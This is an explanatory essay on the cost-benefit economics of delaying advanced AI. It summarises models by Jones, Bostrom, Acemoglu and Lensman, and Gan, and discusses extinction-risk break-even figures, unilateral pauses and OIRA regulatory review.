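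Counting years of life changes those rows a lot, because most people who die in a given year are old. If the cures gave each person ten more years, while extinction would take about 44 years from the average American, the 0.44 points would fall to 0.1. The bottom row is probably too high as well. An economy growing at 10% would more than double in ten years, and people that rich would pay more for safety than a fixed $10 million VSL implies.

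The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%. At that level, a delay with a one-time cost of 1% of GDP would have to remove almost a third of the risk to be worth its cost, and the delays in the other rows would not be worth theirs even if they removed all of it. The AI experts put the chance at 1.1%. At that level, a delay that cost $3 trillion would have to remove about 8% of the risk, and one that cost $38 trillion would have to remove all of it.

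Combining the superforecasters' risk estimate with the growth in the bottom row would be a mistake, though, because AI powerful enough to raise growth to 10% is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. Someone who expects that growth should usually expect more risk too.

A rule can also slow AI development by more than the delay it imposes, because companies may stop investing when they don't know what the law will require. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability might be extended.

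### How much risk the growth is worth

Before he modelled spending on AI risk, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked when society should use a dangerous AI at all. A journal published the paper the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In its simplest model, each year of using the AI raises everyone's consumption and carries a small chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until:

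> value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, based on a $10 million VSL and 40 remaining years. That is roughly six times American consumption per person. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, growth divided by risk is 10, which is more than six, so using the AI is worthwhile, at least for a while. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5 and society should never start. Jones made up both risks to show how sensitive the answer is.

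How long people should use the AI depends on their risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk on the day society adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

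| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth adds little in the second row. On Jones's scale, with a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 6 units of utility today and only 7 with infinite consumption. If incomes would otherwise stand still, that gain would justify a risk of up to 1 in 7, or 14%. Ordinary growth would deliver half the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%.

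Longer lives don't lose their value in this way. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At Jones's 1% yearly discount rate, this makes a life a third more valuable even if consumption never changes. That gain alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction. Jones writes that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". The same reasoning applies to the cures in the earlier table.

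Jones's limits are far above the 0.001% that Growiec and Prettner calculate for a risk aversion of 2. His are a better guide to what a US analysis would conclude, because he starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) that agencies would recognise.

Population cancels out here too, so a domestic-only analysis would give the same limits on risk as a global one if Americans gained as much per person as everyone else. If they gained more, because the leading developers are American, the risk worth taking would be higher for them. Their wealth would lower it, because poorer people benefit more from extra consumption and so have more reason to take risks for it.

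The model doesn't include the option most advocates of slowing AI want, which is to wait until the technology is safer. Jones notes this and says his limits apply once further waiting no longer lowers the risk.

### The best delay for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would give people the most remaining life. He counts only people who already exist, as most government analysis roughly does. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

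He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone then faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

The 97% limit comes from comparing average lifespans and is not a level of risk that Bostrom recommends. It also depends heavily on the assumptions. If success extended average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%. Discounting the original lifespans at 3% a year lowers the limit to about 44%, and 7% lowers it to about 26%, because years in the distant future then count for almost nothing. Agencies discount, so an official analysis would be much closer to Jones's 25% to 30% than to 97%.

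The better comparison is between launching now and launching later. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, 1 person in 40 dies each year before the launch. If the risk of disaster is currently 20%, each of those people loses an 80% chance of a very long life. Another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 1/40 × 80%, or 2 percentage points. With the actual American death rate of about 0.9% a year, it would need to lower the risk by roughly 0.7 points.

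Both figures are far above the 0.009 points that justified losing 1% of GDP. A delay that postpones the end of ageing therefore needs a far larger reduction in risk to justify it than one that only loses money. Whether AI would end ageing, and how soon after launch, matters more here than any estimate of lost GDP.

Even so, Bostrom finds that a delay of a few years is typically best when the initial risk is high and safety improves steadily. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because a long wait achieves little. A 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay in most cases.

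He also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Safety researchers would learn fastest just after a system became ready, when they could test it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then hold it back for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests keep failing, the wait should be longer. A pause today would come at a stage when each month of research adds less protection.

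This is an average over people with different interests. Someone with a fatal illness has much more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old does. Bostrom's answer also assumes that survivors would share the medical benefits, which a government could not take for granted.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody does any safety research, because people learn over time whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. A disaster may be coming, and if it comes, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so society should start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as it becomes more confident.

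A sector should switch when the extra annual output exceeds the expected annual loss from being trapped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old technology produces $100 billion a year and the new one produces $110 billion. After a disaster, the new technology would do $160 billion of harm a year, for a net loss of $50 billion a year. The discount rate is 5%, and the old technology's value grows by 1% a year and the new one's by 3%.

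A trapped sector loses its old output, worth 100 ÷ (0.05 − 0.01) = $2,500 billion, and suffers net harm of 50 ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = $2,500 billion. Switching therefore risks $5,000 billion to gain $10 billion a year, so it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster is below 0.2%.

If the new technology grows by 4% instead of 3%, the net harm rises to $5,000 billion, and the sector should switch only if the yearly chance is below 0.13%. So in this model, a more promising technology can warrant a slower introduction, because its harms grow along with its abilities and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous future benefit. But faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the old one, and in the early years this can outweigh the reasons for delay.

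The result depends on the assumption that harm after a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits and grows in proportion to its power. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how widely it uses the technology. If people learn about the dangers mainly by using AI, delaying its use also delays that learning. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

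The model measures harm in money, sector by sector, so it fits mass unemployment or cyberattacks better than extinction. But it suggests a cheaper policy than a general pause. Companies bear only part of the harm they cause, so they adopt AI too quickly. If a government can't tax each sector according to its danger, it can still ban AI in the most dangerous ones until the risk is low enough. For example, a ban on using AI to run power grids would preserve most of AI's benefits.

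### Sure benefits and speculative dangers

Many opponents of slowing AI think these calculations give too much weight to a danger that nobody has observed. They argue that a government should not give up benefits it can count on, such as the help AI already provides in writing software and searching for drugs, to guard against extinction, which they consider conjecture. The Oman Observer column *The right way to regulate AI* makes a milder version of the argument. It says that a pause may be advisable, but that fears should rest on more than speculation because a pause would delay real benefits.

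In reply, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have a duty under international law to act against extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about its probability. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious and irreversible harm. They point out that most experts who warn about extinction don't claim it is likely, only that nobody can rule it out.

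Under the principle, a government shouldn't ignore the danger, but the principle doesn't determine how much to give up to reduce it. It also applies to the harms of slowing AI, because someone who dies waiting for a delayed cure has suffered an irreversible harm too.

Another reply is that certainty has no special status in cost-benefit analysis. A 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 340 million Americans is worth as much as saving 340,000 for sure, at least while the VSL applies. The benefits that would make a long delay expensive are also uncertain. AI already helps programmers, but 10% growth and the end of ageing are as speculative as extinction. The cost of a rule should include only the benefits it would postpone, and a rule about future systems leaves existing ones in use.

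The sceptics still have a good point, because a delay has to lower the risk to be justified, and nobody has measured how much a year of waiting would lower it. An analyst who can't explain what researchers would do with the year has a weak case for delay, however large the danger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related point that if the leading arguments for AI risk are weaker than they look, spending on poverty, global health or climate change becomes relatively more attractive.

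In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. A measure that costs $1 billion and delays nothing breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.00003 percentage points, so evidence far too weak to justify a pause could still justify it.

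### Pausing while rivals continue

For a country that hosts AI developers, slowing AI can look more expensive in a domestic-only analysis than in a global one. If a US rule stops American companies from selling an advanced system and a Chinese company sells one instead, the profits move abroad. A global analysis would offset the American loss with the Chinese gain, but a domestic-only analysis counts only the loss.

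The rule also achieves less, because the foreign system could cause the same catastrophe. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two effects combine.

| Who pauses | US cost | Fall in extinction risk (percentage points) | US benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and its rivals | $300 billion | 0.05 | $1.7 trillion | 5.7 |
| The United States alone | $500 billion | 0.01 | $340 billion | 0.7 |

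The joint pause passes easily and the unilateral one fails, though the danger and the VSL are the same. If a less careful rival took the lead, a unilateral pause could raise the risk, and then no VSL would justify it. A country with no leading developers would lose some use of AI but few profits, so its analysis would justify more restraint than the American one, though it can't impose that restraint on American companies.

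The outcome of slowing AI depends largely on how far behind the rivals are. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes ways to control when American companies develop AI above a chosen level of capability. The proposal responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could already require American companies to pace themselves, with little preparation. It estimates that the closest rival country is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the most advanced American AI stopped improving.

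The economist Li Gan uses that year as a deadline in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models a company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and reach each stage of development no more than 12 months late. The scenario's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way.

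The solution is for the company to put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow its original development path late. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so after a one-year delay the company can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

This plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. Those losses apply if safety research only just works well enough. Under the scenario's central estimate of research productivity, the cheapest plan of this kind begins with seven and a half months of safety work and costs 4.1% of the five-year value.

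Gan doesn't convert the lost services into dollars or compare them with the danger. Suppose Americans would value the services at 10% of GDP a year. Losing 13% of that value over five years would cost about $2 trillion, so the plan would break even if it cut extinction risk by 0.06 percentage points. Gan's catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, which some people might survive. But the plan lowers the probability of that catastrophe by 67 percentage points, so it would break even if only one in a thousand such catastrophes killed everyone. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.03% estimate would reject the plan, because even eliminating the entire risk would fall short of the break-even reduction.

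The deadline is a harder constraint than the money. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate, the company must either exceed the risk limit or let the rival catch up. A pause without safety research doesn't help much. It stops the company from building more dangerous systems, but the ones already in use can still cause a catastrophe. In this model, the rival only sets the deadline and doesn't slow down or race harder in response to American restraint.

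An international agreement would help with both problems in the table by keeping profits from moving abroad and making the pause cover more of the risk. A unilateral delay makes the most sense when it is shorter than the country's lead, when researchers have a plan for the time, or when it helps persuade the rival to stop as well.

### Who tests the decision to do nothing

A US agency that wanted to slow AI would need authority from Congress. For a major rule, it would also have to analyse the costs and benefits, then send the rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House budget office that reviews regulations. An agency that does nothing faces no similar review.

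In *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), the legal scholar Michael Livermore thinks that how agencies choose what to work on matters more for catastrophic risks than any flaw in cost-benefit analysis. He explains that regulatory review works well for stopping agencies that do too much. But agencies set their own priorities under pressure from courts, Congress, the president and interest groups, and nothing requires them to start with the rules that would do the most good. Courts seldom help, because a judge won't usually strike down one rule on the ground that the agency should have worked on another.

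An AI rule costing $300 billion would have to come with an argument that it lowers the risk by 0.009 percentage points, while a decision to let development continue needs no estimate of the risk of doing so. If an agency has the power to act, a member of the public can petition it for a rule and sue if it refuses, as happened with greenhouse gases in the Supreme Court case *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

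OIRA's review of the benefit-cost analysis probably wouldn't block a frontier AI rule that the president wanted. Agencies withdraw only about 6% of rules during OIRA review, often for political reasons. Many analyses are short, and some agencies write them after deciding what the rule will say. OIRA has more influence over narrow technical rules with detailed analyses, where it may push for a weaker version if the costs look too high. An administration that opposed AI regulation could cite a poor benefit-cost ratio to stop a rule, but it could also stop the rule without one.

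Companies challenge most large rules in court. Judges can reject a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", but they have usually let an agency make debatable assumptions if it explains them. An agency that used a standard discount rate, published its break-even figure and explained why it expected the rule to meet that figure would have a fairly strong defense of its economic analysis. The agency's legal authority would be easier to attack. Since 2024, courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and Congress wrote most existing laws without advanced AI in mind.

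Livermore's remedy is a regular Catastrophic Risk Review, led by OIRA, that would look for worthwhile measures nobody has proposed. OIRA has done something similar before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies "prompt letters" suggesting rules whose benefits appeared to exceed their costs. Under Barack Obama, agencies had to search their existing rules for ones worth changing.

The new review would invite public comments and cover research funding and legislation as well as regulation. For AI, officials could compare a delay with safety research, testing requirements or an offer to negotiate with China, and calculate a break-even figure for each. They could do the same for leaving things as they are. OIRA has too few staff for its existing work, so Livermore wants the administration to ask Congress for extra money before the review starts.
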